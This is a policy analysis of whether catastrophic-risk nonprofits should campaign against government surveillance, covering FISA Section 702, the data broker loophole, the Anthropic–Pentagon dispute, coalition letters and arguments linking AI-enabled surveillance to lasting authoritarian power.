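# Should Catastrophic-Risk Organizations Campaign Against Government Surveillance?

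## What the decision is and why it came up in 2026

A catastrophic-risk organization is a nonprofit that mainly works to prevent civilization-scale catastrophes from advanced AI, engineered pathogens or nuclear weapons. Examples are the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety. Some of these organizations, the frontier-risk groups, work on risks from the most capable AI systems, and the events of 2026 affected them most. They usually do research, advise officials and lobby for rules on AI developers. Other nonprofits, the civil liberties groups, have worked on government surveillance for decades. They include the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

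The decision is whether a catastrophic-risk organization should take public positions on surveillance that governments already carry out, as opposed to surveillance that some future AI system might make possible. "Taking up a campaign" can involve very different amounts of work. The smallest step is signing a letter that another group has drafted, usually for lawmakers to read. This takes a few hours of staff time and may do some harm to the organization's reputation if the letter turns out badly. An organization can go further and publish its own statement, file a brief in someone else's lawsuit, give money to a civil liberties group or lobby on a single bill. The largest commitment is a staffed program, with lawyers or lobbyists who work on surveillance for years. An argument against a staffed program may not apply to signing a letter, so it matters which of these people have in mind when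 they disagree.

### Four test campaigns

It also matters which surveillance they have in mind. Four campaigns that differ in their targets, venues and politics serve as test cases.

Campaigners for warrants want Congress to require a court order before US agencies search intelligence databases for Americans' messages or buy Americans' personal records from commercial sellers. Agencies now do both without asking a judge. EFF, the Brennan Center for Justice (a law and policy institute) and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) do much of the campaign's work outside Congress. In Congress, Senators Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Mike Lee, a Republican, back a bill called the Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026.

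Campaigns against police facial recognition mostly take place in city councils and state legislatures. An officer submits an image of an unknown person, often from a security camera, and software compares it with a database of mugshots, license photographs or pictures from the web and returns the most likely matches. In January 2020, a false match led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed. Campaigners, including the ACLU and the digital rights group Fight for the Future, ask for a ban on police use or at least a moratorium. In 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to pass a ban.

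Commercial spyware is software that private firms sell to governments for breaking into phones. Once it is on a phone, the operator can read everything the owner can, including messages that encryption protects in transit. Pegasus, from the Israeli firm NSO Group, is the best-known product. Campaigners ask for sanctions on the sellers, export controls, and limits on what their own governments may buy. A US executive order of March 2023 partly met these demands by barring agencies from using commercial spyware that poses a significant security risk to the United States or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, finds many of the infections, and Access Now and Amnesty International do much of the advocacy.

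Immigration surveillance is the use of all these tools, and others, to find people for deportation. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) draws on other agencies' files, license plate readers, face scans and purchased data. In April 2025 it gave the software company Palantir a contract of about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track each case. Campaigners want to stop other agencies from sharing records with ICE, end particular contracts and restrict agents' use of face scans in the street. The Latino organizing group Mijente and the legal group Just Futures Law have led this campaign, along with the ACLU. It overlaps with the campaign for warrants because ICE and the Border Patrol both buy location data.

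### Section 702 and the data broker loophole

The campaign for warrants is the one with a deadline, and its two halves rest on different law.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), enacted in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the calls, emails and messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each person. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the process. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification, which contains the procedures for choosing targets and for handling and searching the data collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reviews the certification and can approve it for up to a year. The government then sends directives to phone, email and cloud companies, which must comply.

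A target does not have to be a suspect. The Brennan Center's *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act* (2026) gives the example of a journalist in London with sources in the British government. If an agency expects those sources to reveal something about relations with the United States, it may target the journalist, and any American's messages to the journalist then enter the database too. The government calls this incidental collection. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an overview on the news site anoni.net, cites official figures of an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, so the number of Americans whose messages are collected this way is presumably large.

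The dispute is over how the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and other agencies search the database for particular Americans' messages, which they do without a warrant. Under the main reform proposals, an official could still check whether a person's messages are in the database but would need a court order to read them. The proposals make exceptions for emergencies, people who consent and some searches about cyberattacks.

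Neither side disputes that the FBI has misused these searches. According to the Brennan Center, agents have looked up protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a political campaign. The FBI's count of searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, and defenders of the law credit internal rules that Congress wrote into statute in 2024. But in August 2024 Justice Department overseers found that the FBI had been using a search tool that bypassed those rules, and nobody had counted the searches it ran, so the actual decline may be smaller than the FBI's count suggests.

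The case for Section 702 is strongest for the program as a whole. The Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (June 2026) quotes a warning from the Joint Chiefs of Staff that losing the program would "significantly impair U.S. security", and the government says that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief relies on it. These claims don't bear directly on the proposed warrant requirement, which would apply only to searches for Americans. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2023 that it had received little justification for the value of nearly five million such searches by the FBI. A critic of the warrant requirement at the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law (2026) describes the current bills as repackaged versions of proposals that Congress rejected in 2024. But one more vote in the House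 that year would have carried the requirement.

The data broker loophole lets government agencies buy personal information that they might otherwise need a warrant to obtain. It has nothing to do with foreigners or the intelligence court. For example, a weather app records a phone's location, and the app's maker sells the record, directly or through advertising firms, to a data broker, a company that collects and resells personal information. The broker then sells it to a government agency. In 2018 the Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to make a phone company hand over a customer's past locations. Agencies have taken the view that the ruling doesn't apply to data they buy.

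A California county used purchased location data to track how many people were attending church services, according to *A Bad Few Weeks for Mass Surveillance* (2026), by the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. The data were precise enough to distinguish visits to individual buildings on a church's grounds. The paper also reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention paid $420,000 for locations from tens of millions of phones to monitor compliance with curfews and visits to schools. One broker that sells to governments was collecting more than 17 billion location signals a day from about a billion phones, and the Federal Trade Commission found that its data could easily be used to identify individuals. The House passed a bill to close the loophole in 2024, with votes from both parties, but the Senate never voted on it.

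### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Until 2026, a frontier-risk group could treat government surveillance as an issue for other organizations. That became harder in February, when a leading AI company and the Pentagon fell out, partly over surveillance. The Pentagon later canceled its contracts with the company.

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal warfare by fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), drawing on the appeals court's opinion, reports that Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24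 February and gave the company three days to accept the new term, and that Anthropic refused on 26 February.

On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Hegseth responded by designating Anthropic a supply chain risk to national security, a label for vendors whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. They also ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defense contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

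The two sides seemed to agree about surveillance, but they disagreed about how much of it the law forbids. In February, Fox News quoted a Pentagon spokesman in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* as saying that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, and that such surveillance was illegal. In a statement that Axios reported in *AI's mass surveillance problem*, Amodei pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, browsing and associations without a warrant. A capable model can combine records that may each be innocuous into a picture of a person's whole life, and can do this for very many people at once. A contract that allows every lawful use would seem to allow this too, so the data broker loophole was close to the center of the dispute.

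Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, read the clash differently, telling Axios that it had more to do with personalities and politics than with policy. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to want full control of its tools within the law, though he also blamed the lack of clear rules for the distrust on both sides. Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), took the surveillance question seriously enough to file a court brief on what AI tools could do with the data that the Pentagon and other agencies already hold (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

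Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company and denied it due process, and she permanently blocked the designation in her case. MeriTalk reported that she left the department free to choose another vendor by lawful means. In Washington, a panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court there, voted 2–1 on 25 September to uphold the department's separate decision to exclude Claude under a 2018 procurement law. The California ruling does not undo the D.C. Circuit's.

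Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the petition because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a forecast. The case concerns what the government may do to a supplier that refuses its terms, so it will not settle whether agencies may buy Americans' data, which remains a question for Congress.

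### The lapse of Section 702 and the fight over renewal

Meanwhile, Congress could not agree on Section 702, the subject of the other half of the warrant campaign. The law was due to expire on 20 April 2026, and lawmakers extended it twice for short periods. On 11 June the House rejected another extension by 218 votes to 198, and on 12 June the law expired for the first time since it passed in 2008.

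Accounts of the cause differ. Most reports point to Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, as acting Director of National Intelligence, which turned many Democrats against renewal. The choice also worried some Republicans. McDaniel (2026), reporting for NPR, quotes Senate Majority Leader John Thune as saying that the country did not need a "weaponized" intelligence director. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), EPIC instead blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. Both explanations may be right, but a new director would remove only the first obstacle.

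The lapse did not stop the surveillance. Collection requires the court's yearly approval, which the court had given in March, and the law keeps existing orders in force until they expire. The expiry date is usually taken to be 17 March 2027. After that, according to the Congressional Research Service, the government would generally have to go to the court for each target and show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be a far heavier burden than anything in the warrant proposals, which is why supporters of the law are in a hurry.

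November's midterm elections added to the hurry, because Democrats won both houses of Congress and the new members take their seats in January. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a firm supporter of Section 702, wants to renew it before then. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) cites an interview in which he said that otherwise "it's going to be a very different 702" that passes in early 2027. Senator Mark Warner, Himes's counterpart in the Senate, also wants renewal this year. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, has described the method, which is to attach Section 702 to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress nearly always passes. Members who want the defense bill would then have to accept Section 702 too.

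Wyden opposes any renewal this session without major reforms, and said in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) that he had never felt so close to winning them. On 12 November, EFF and more than 25 other groups urged Congress not to use the defense bill for renewal, and asked for a warrant requirement and an end to the data broker loophole. As of 18 November, House and Senate negotiators had not settled whether the bill would include Section 702, and *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, published on 4 December, still treats the matter as open. Forecasts deserve some caution, since prediction markets in June pointed to renewal by the end of July.

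An organization that wants to influence the outcome therefore has perhaps a few weeks if the defense bill includes the renewal, and about three months if it does not. The data broker loophole has no expiry date, but its opponents hope to close it in the same legislation. On 10 June, two days before the lapse, Amodei included closing the loophole in a set of AI policy recommendations. The other three test campaigns do not depend on these dates.

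### Considerations on each side

Several arguments favor campaigning. Some catastrophic-risk organizations try to prevent a small group from seizing lasting power, among other disasters, and AI surveillance could help such a group keep control. Civil liberties groups have lawyers, members and contacts in both parties, and might help these organizations in return when Congress considers AI safety bills or a federal law that would block state AI laws (known as preemption). People may also be more willing to listen to an organization's warnings about future AI systems if it objects to what governments do with AI today.

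There are also reasons not to campaign. Civil liberties groups have worked on surveillance for decades, so one more organization may change very little. A group that takes a position on surveillance, especially in immigration enforcement, could lose support in one party that it needs for its main work. Many safety policies depend on monitoring chips, computing customers, AI developers or laboratory orders, and opponents of those policies may use the group's own arguments against surveillance to attack them. A group can also gradually shift its staff time and public identity toward the new issue without anyone deciding to. US tax law limits how much some nonprofits may lobby, and funders may have given their money for other work.

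## What catastrophic-risk organizations have and have not done on surveillance

In December 2025, 27 organizations asked the House Judiciary Committee to reform Section 702. Their demands included a warrant requirement and an end to the data broker loophole. Most of the signers, listed by the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), were civil liberties, civil rights and press freedom groups, and a few were groups on the right, such as Americans for Prosperity. No catastrophic-risk organization signed, and the letter does not mention AI. By August 2026, four frontier-risk groups had publicly backed at least one of those two demands.

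The four groups fit the label "catastrophic-risk organization" to different degrees. The Future of Life Institute has worked on AI and other large-scale risks since 2014. Encode AI began as a student movement and now lobbies for rules on AI developers. The Alliance for Secure AI campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) lobbies on emerging technology in general, and catastrophic risk is only part of its work, so a strict definition might exclude it. Excluding ARI would leave out what seems to be the most detailed work on surveillance law by any of the four.

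### From the Pentagon dispute to Section 702

The Alliance for Secure AI was the first of these groups to act with others, in the last week of February 2026, before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic had passed. It wrote to congressional committees with Common Cause, a democracy group, and Young Americans for Liberty, a libertarian student organization. Common Cause's *Pete Hegseth vs. Anthropic* gives the text of the letter. The groups wanted Hegseth and other officials to testify about the terms they were demanding from AI companies. They also wanted Congress to obtain documents on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons from the Pentagon, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and they asked for regular reports on which AI systems the Pentagon uses for classified work and under what rules. Congress could have granted all three requests without changing what any agency may collect or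 buy.

On 27 February, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, called domestic mass surveillance a red line and urged lawmakers to write that limit into law (*Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum*, 2026). Most of the statement is about autonomous weapons, and Tegmark did not spell out what a surveillance law would prohibit. The Pentagon also said that mass surveillance of Americans was illegal, so a law that only repeated the prohibition might not have settled whether agencies could keep buying data in bulk.

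The same vagueness appears in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026), a letter of 5 March in which former officials, executives and advocates asked Congress for "clear statutory policy" on AI in domestic surveillance. The signers included Brad Carson, ARI's president, and Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, which veterans of the atomic bomb project founded in 1945 and which still works on nuclear weapons. Michael Hayden, who ran the National Security Agency when it began wiretapping Americans without warrants after September 2001, also signed. The request was evidently broad enough for people who might disagree about any particular bill.

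ARI first treated the dispute as a question of how the government buys technology. In *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply-Chain Risk*, Rocco warned on ARI's behalf that the designation could stifle American innovators. ARI also objected to a draft federal purchasing rule that would let agencies use any AI they bought for "any lawful government purpose". MacKenzie's *ARI warns GSA* summarizes ARI's argument that a lawful use may still violate public norms on matters such as privacy and policing.

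The debate over Section 702 gave these groups a specific demand to support. On 19 March, 133 organizations, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI, sent congressional leaders a letter urging them not to renew the law without closing the data broker loophole (Demand Progress, 2026). Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, organized the letter with the Project On Government Oversight. In the opening paragraph of their release, *133 AI, Civil Rights, Labor & Privacy Groups Urge Congress to Oppose FISA Reauth* (2026), the organizers named eight signers, including the Future of Life Institute, a teachers' union and MoveOn. They presumably thought an AI group's name would help.

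This letter was easy for a frontier-risk group to sign. Its subject line began with artificial intelligence, and its argument started from the Pentagon's reported wish to analyze purchased data with AI. The signers asked only for the loophole to be closed. They did not ask for a warrant requirement for searches of the Section 702 database, so a group could sign without taking a view on the FBI's searches.

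The anti-nuclear groups Snake River Alliance, Nuclear Watch South and Ohio Nuclear Free Network also signed. They are weak precedents for an organization like the Nuclear Threat Initiative because they are regional and spend much of their effort on reactors, waste and nearby weapons sites. Peace Action, which grew out of the campaign for a nuclear freeze, is a closer match. All of them may have signed as members of a wider progressive coalition, without seeing any connection between surveillance and nuclear risk.

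A week earlier, about 90 organizations had sent a different letter on Section 702 (Free Press, 2026). They too wanted the data broker loophole closed, along with a warrant requirement and two other reforms. One anti-nuclear group, Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety, signed, but no frontier-risk group did. The signers warned Democrats against supporting "Stephen Miller's warrantless surveillance agenda", a reference to the White House adviser. Unlike the later letter, this one went only to Democrats and did not mention AI. Either difference might explain why no frontier-risk group signed, but it is also possible that nobody asked them.

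Mentioning AI in a letter does not seem to be enough to get frontier-risk groups to sign it. On 24 April, 38 organizations wrote to the leaders of both parties, warning that AI would "supercharge" the risks of surveillance (Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, 2026). No frontier-risk group signed this letter either. Its warning about AI takes up one short paragraph near the end, whereas the March letter was entirely about AI.

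The Alliance for Secure AI signed again on 1 June, this time a letter from EPIC (2026) supporting a much longer list of reforms. The letter covers both halves of the warrant campaign. The signers also wanted to narrow the definition of the companies that must help with Section 702 collection, which Congress had widened in 2024 to one that could cover a great many ordinary businesses. Finally, they wanted a larger role for the outside lawyers who present privacy arguments to the intelligence court. These last two reforms have little to do with AI. By signing, the Alliance endorsed most of the civil liberties groups' program on Section 702, considerably more than the Future of Life Institute or Encode did in March. Neither of those groups signed the June letter, nor did ARI.

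### ARI's case for a warrant, and Anthropic's position

ARI joined a separate letter on 18 June, six days after Section 702 lapsed. The Consumer Federation of America (2026) published the House version, in which 14 organizations asked the heads of the Judiciary and Intelligence committees for a warrant requirement and an end to the data broker loophole. In ARI's release, *Civil Society Groups Urge Congress to Close Surveillance Loopholes Supercharged by AI*, Rocco also gives the number as 14 but lists 15 names. The list includes the National Hispanic Media Coalition, which is not on the House letter and may have signed only the parallel letter to the Senate.

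Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) later argued the case in its own name. Two of its papers, *Congress Can Ensure AI Doesn’t Turbocharge Mass Surveillance* and *Security Without a Blank Check* (2026), endorse the Government Surveillance Reform Act, the bill from Senators Wyden and Lee. The second, from 20 August, addresses the objection that a warrant requirement would slow investigations. ARI replies that officials with good reason to think an American is involved in a threat can probably show probable cause, and that the bill has an exception for emergencies.

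The paper also relies on *United States v. Hasbajrami*. In 2019 a federal appeals court held in that case that collecting someone's messages under Section 702 and later searching the database for them are separate events under the Fourth Amendment. In 2025 the trial court concluded that searching it for an American's messages requires a warrant. The intelligence court disagrees, so ARI wants Congress to decide the matter by statute.

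This argument is weakest for searches early in an investigation. An agent trying to find out whether an American is involved in a plot may not have probable cause yet, so a warrant requirement would block some of those searches. ARI responds by citing the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's doubts about the value of searches for Americans. That is a reasonable answer about the average search, but it doesn't tell us much about the rare, very important searches that supporters of the current law worry about.

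Anthropic also wants to close the data broker loophole, but it is a company, so its position should not count as a nonprofit's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his essay of 10 June, Amodei paired this demand with a proposed ban on fully autonomous weapons in domestic law enforcement. Anthropic was in court at the time over a dispute that partly concerned such data, so it had its own interest in the question. Its view on the other half of the warrant campaign is less clear. EPIC's *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data* cites a New Yorker article suggesting that Anthropic was willing to let its models analyze Section 702 data, including Americans' messages. Amodei thanks Carson in his acknowledgments for comments on a draft, so the company and ARI had at least some contact on these subjects.

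These groups have done little on surveillance compared with their other work. The Future of Life Institute's contribution on surveillance in March was one signature. Early that month, it launched an $8 million advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human" in five states, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026).

### Encode's move from surveillance to frontier AI

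Encode, by contrast, first focused on the use of algorithms in criminal justice. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, at age 15, as Encode Justice. It worked on two of the four test campaigns in its early years, according to a profile by InfluenceWatch, a website that the conservative Capital Research Center runs. In 2021 Encode supported a national ban on facial recognition, and that September it held a week of action against facial recognition in schools with the ACLU of Massachusetts and the Student Immigrant Movement. It also published a blog post accusing ICE of rigging its algorithms to keep immigrants in jail. InfluenceWatch is unsympathetic to the group, but these are simple matters of fact, and the profile cites press coverage for the school campaign.

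By 2024 Encode was working on AI safety legislation instead. CalMatters' *Sneha Revanur* records that its founder testified on 2 April and 18 June 2024 on SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. The governor vetoed it. Encode then co-sponsored a weaker bill, SB 53, which became law in 2025. According to an Encode AI release, the law applies only to the few companies that train the most powerful models and requires them to publish their safety protocols and report major incidents.

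Revanur explained the change in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. In 2020, Revanur worried that people would overestimate biased or unreliable software and give it authority it wasn't good enough to have. Friends argued that more capable AI would be a bigger danger, but they mostly failed to persuade Revanur. ChatGPT came out during Revanur's first year at college, and using language models every day persuaded Revanur that society was underestimating AI.

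On this account, Encode changed its focus because its founder, Revanur, changed her mind about what AI would be able to do. She did not say that the surveillance work had failed, or that it had hurt the group's reputation with people who care about catastrophic risk. But Encode also became a more professional lobbying organization, because it had relied on high school and college volunteers and Revanur found it hard to turn their efforts into political results. Some of the early campaigns may have ended because of that change rather than a new view about AI.

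Part of the older concern remains. Revanur told 80,000 Hours that the executive branch will probably understand powerful AI before Congress and the courts do, which could upset the balance between them. She would prefer to address this by having the other two branches adopt AI faster, and limits on surveillance did not come up in that part of the conversation. She also said that when allies want Encode's support for their own bills, it follows internal "bright lines" about what it will endorse, and its general counsel checks child-safety bills for their effects on free speech.

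Encode has worked on both surveillance and frontier AI, but mostly one after the other, so it is weak evidence that a small organization can campaign on both at once. Since it began working on frontier models, its clearest action on surveillance has been signing the March 2026 letter. Its earlier work may have made signing easier, since Encode already knew the ACLU and had taken stronger positions before. A group that has worked only on catastrophic risk would not have that history.

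### Organizations that are not on the letters

From December 2025 to August 2026, coalitions sent Congress at least seven letters about Section 702. The Center for AI Safety, ControlAI, PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) signed none of the seven. Neither did the Nuclear Threat Initiative or any group that works mainly on biosecurity.

Absence from any one letter is weak evidence of an organization's position. EFF has campaigned against Section 702 for years but signed only three of the seven letters, while the ACLU signed six. EFF did not sign the March letter from 133 groups, although it wants the loophole closed. An organization may be missing because nobody invited it, the deadline was too short for its board, it was writing its own letter, or it objected to some of the wording. Absence from all seven is slightly better evidence, and it suggests that the four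 AI groups are not regular members of this coalition. It is not evidence that any of them refused to sign or that they support warrantless searches.

Most of these organizations, or people who work for them, have endorsed one document, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). ControlAI, PauseAI and the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) endorsed it, as did the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI. Three people from the Center for AI Safety and Malo Bourgon of MIRI signed as individuals. Under the declaration, AI must not curtail individual liberty or freedom of speech and association, and people should be able to see, correct and delete their personal data. But it does not mention surveillance, warrants or government purchases of data, and someone could endorse every clause while supporting Section 702 as it stands.

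The timing may explain some of this. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is dated 26–28 January, a month before the Pentagon dispute peaked. The coalition's breadth is another likely reason. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice both endorsed the declaration, and a clause on a pending intelligence bill could easily have driven away signers.

The seven letters provide almost no evidence about the positions of organizations outside the United States. ControlAI is based in London and CeSIA in France, and American campaigners writing to Congress about an American statute would not normally approach either. Other coalitions have written letters about police use of live facial recognition in Britain and spyware scandals in the European Union, and a group's absence from the American letters doesn't show where it stands on those issues.

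One international declaration addresses both catastrophic risk and surveillance. It comes from The Elders, a group of former heads of government and other public figures that Nelson Mandela founded in 2007 and that works on threats including nuclear weapons and pandemics. The declaration warns of catastrophic biological, chemical and nuclear risks from military AI, and in the next paragraph of mass surveillance and the erosion of civil liberties. Its wording is general, like that of the Pro-Human declaration, so endorsing it would not commit a group to a position on facial recognition or spyware.

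### The record by test campaign

The table lists the actions by date, with the test campaign each one bears on. "Purchases" means the data broker half of the warrant campaign, and "searches" means the Section 702 half.

| Organization | Action | Date | Test campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode (as Encode Justice) | Supported a national facial recognition ban and campaigned against the technology in schools, according to InfluenceWatch | 2021 | Facial recognition |
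| Alliance for Secure AI | Asked Congress to investigate the Pentagon's terms, with Common Cause and Young Americans for Liberty | February 2026 | None directly |
| Future of Life Institute | Asked for a law against AI-enabled domestic mass surveillance | 27 February 2026 | None directly |
| ControlAI, PauseAI, CeSIA and others | Endorsed general clauses on liberty and privacy in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | March 2026 | None directly |
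| Future of Life Institute, Encode, Alliance for Secure AI | Signed the 133-group letter from Demand Progress | 19 March 2026 | Warrants (purchases) |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Signed the letter from EPIC | 1 June 2026 | Warrants (purchases and searches) |
| Anthropic (a company) | Amodei called for an end to the data broker loophole | 10 June 2026 | Warrants (purchases) |
| ARI | Signed the letter that the Consumer Federation of America published | 18 June 2026 | Warrants (purchases and searches) |
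| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Published a paper in support of a warrant requirement | 20 August 2026 | Warrants (purchases and searches) |

Every specific demand from 2026 in the table is part of the warrant campaign. Facial recognition appears once, in an entry from before Encode took up frontier AI, and spyware and immigration do not appear. This pattern might suggest that these groups will act when the issue is AI and warrants but stay out when it is immigration.

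The best evidence for the second half of that claim is a letter of 18 August from the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026). None of its twenty signatories was a catastrophic-risk organization. They made the same two demands as the June letter that ARI had signed, but argued for them differently. They pointed to a contract between Customs and Border Protection and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company with more than 50 billion face images. They also described software that the Department of Homeland Security had obtained from Palantir and Babel Street for immigration enforcement, and wrote that ICE was monitoring citizens who criticize it.

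This is weaker evidence than it looks. The signers described themselves as advocates for civil rights and marginalized communities, so a group that works on AI catastrophes was not an obvious invitee. Six of the organizations that signed with ARI in June, including the Leadership Conference, signed again in August, so a disagreement over the demands is unlikely.

ARI had also used some of the same examples. Its June paper describes Palantir and Babel Street tools that produce automated threat assessments of people on visas, and ICE's plans to build profiles of people who post negative comments about the agency. ARI asked for a general rule on warrants and purchases, with no special limits on immigration enforcement. Such a rule would still affect ICE, which, like other agencies, buys location data. A group can therefore restrict one part of immigration surveillance without joining the immigration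 campaign. However, the rule would not stop other agencies from sharing their files with ICE or end a contract like Palantir's.

The frontier-risk groups have also been willing to sign alongside immigrant organizations. The Future of Life Institute, Encode and the Alliance for Secure AI signed the March letter, and so did UnidosUS and Welcoming America.

So the first half of the pattern holds up fairly well. In 2026 these groups acted when the Pentagon dispute had put AI surveillance in the news and Congress had a bill to renew. Even then, they did not sign some letters that fit the description, such as the one of 24 April. The second half is mostly untested. None of the seven letters included demands for a ban on facial recognition, limits on spyware or an end to data sharing with ICE, so frontier-risk groups had no chance to sign or turn down such demands. The record would look the same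 whether the groups deliberately avoided immigration or were simply not invited. The organizers know whom they asked, so a group or funder that cares about the difference could probably find out with a few phone calls.

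## Checking whether a surveillance campaign serves the mission

Surveillance isn't a civilization-scale catastrophe in itself, so a catastrophic-risk organization needs a reason to think that it could lead to one. The catastrophe people usually have in mind is a small group that seizes power with the help of AI and never gives it up. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) treats a stable regime of this kind as an existential catastrophe, following the philosopher Toby Ord, whose definition covers the permanent loss of humanity's potential as well as extinction. The argument from today's surveillance to that outcome has five premises:

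1. AI removes most of the human labor that used to limit surveillance.
2. Cheap surveillance helps a ruler find opponents and stop them.
3. A ruler who can do that is more likely to seize power and keep it permanently.
4. The rules and systems that governments adopt now will still be in place when this matters.
5. A campaign now can change those rules and systems.

The argument holds only if all five are true. Someone who was 80 percent confident in each, and treated them as independent, would be only about 33 percent confident that all five are true.

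### Whether AI makes repression cheaper

Authoritarian governments have needed many people to watch everyone else. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, writing for himself in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* on the blog Windows on Theory, points out that one percent of East Germans were informants, in addition to the full-time staff of the Stasi secret police. Informants and officials can leak information or refuse orders. Barak worries that AI agents would do neither and would be loyal to whoever trains or instructs them.

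*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) gives a cost for one part of this work, identifying the people behind online accounts. The researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages. They summarized each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to work out who the person was. The agent correctly identified 226 of them, or 67 percent, and named the wrong person in 25 cases. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so an agency could run the agent on a million accounts for $1 million to $4 million. The agent used clues that a skilled investigator would also have noticed, but at a lower cost.

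Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link a forum account to their LinkedIn page are easier to find than most. When they tested the agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists, it seemed to identify 9 of 33. In the Hacker News test, about one in ten of the names it gave was wrong. That error rate would be a serious problem for police who have to prove their cases in court, but it might not deter a government that wanted to frighten its critics.

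Repression also takes more than identifying people, and AI can't arrest anyone. Barak replies that governments don't need robots because they already have a monopoly on force. He imagines AI agents replacing the staff of the Internal Revenue Service, whose leaders could then open tax investigations into a great many political enemies at once. Each agent might follow the rules but be unable to detect that someone had picked its target for political reasons.

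Governments do use AI against their opponents. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) gives the example of China, which has used it to watch dissidents and repress Uyghurs. But China's government repressed both groups before it had these tools, so we can't tell from this example how much AI added. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) similarly argues that AI in general extends the reach of authoritarian practices and makes them cheaper, but doesn't originate them.

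*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes the opposite prediction. It argues that AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, because a ruler can't threaten an AI agent into obedience and because automation will leave many citizens redundant and angry. The point about obedience is fair if a ruler puts autonomous agents in charge of important decisions, but searching messages and matching faces doesn't require giving AI that much independence. And a ruler with many angry citizens would presumably want more surveillance.

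### Whether cheap surveillance leads to lasting power

The history of dictatorships is somewhat reassuring. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI* (2024), even the most successful totalitarian regimes have rarely survived more than a few decades, and resistance, war or a failed succession usually ended them. Surveillance helps a ruler suppress resistance, and perhaps stop rivals from plotting over the succession, but it does little to prevent defeat in war.

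Surveillance alone would not make a regime permanent. In the profile *Extreme power concentration* (first published in 2025), Hadshar suggests that a government run by AI systems could preserve a dictator's values after the dictator's death, and that a single global power would have no outside enemies. Both would require far more capable AI than the surveillance software agencies buy today. The Center for AI Safety's paper *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) also treats surveillance as one of several factors, along with AI persuasion and autonomous weapons.

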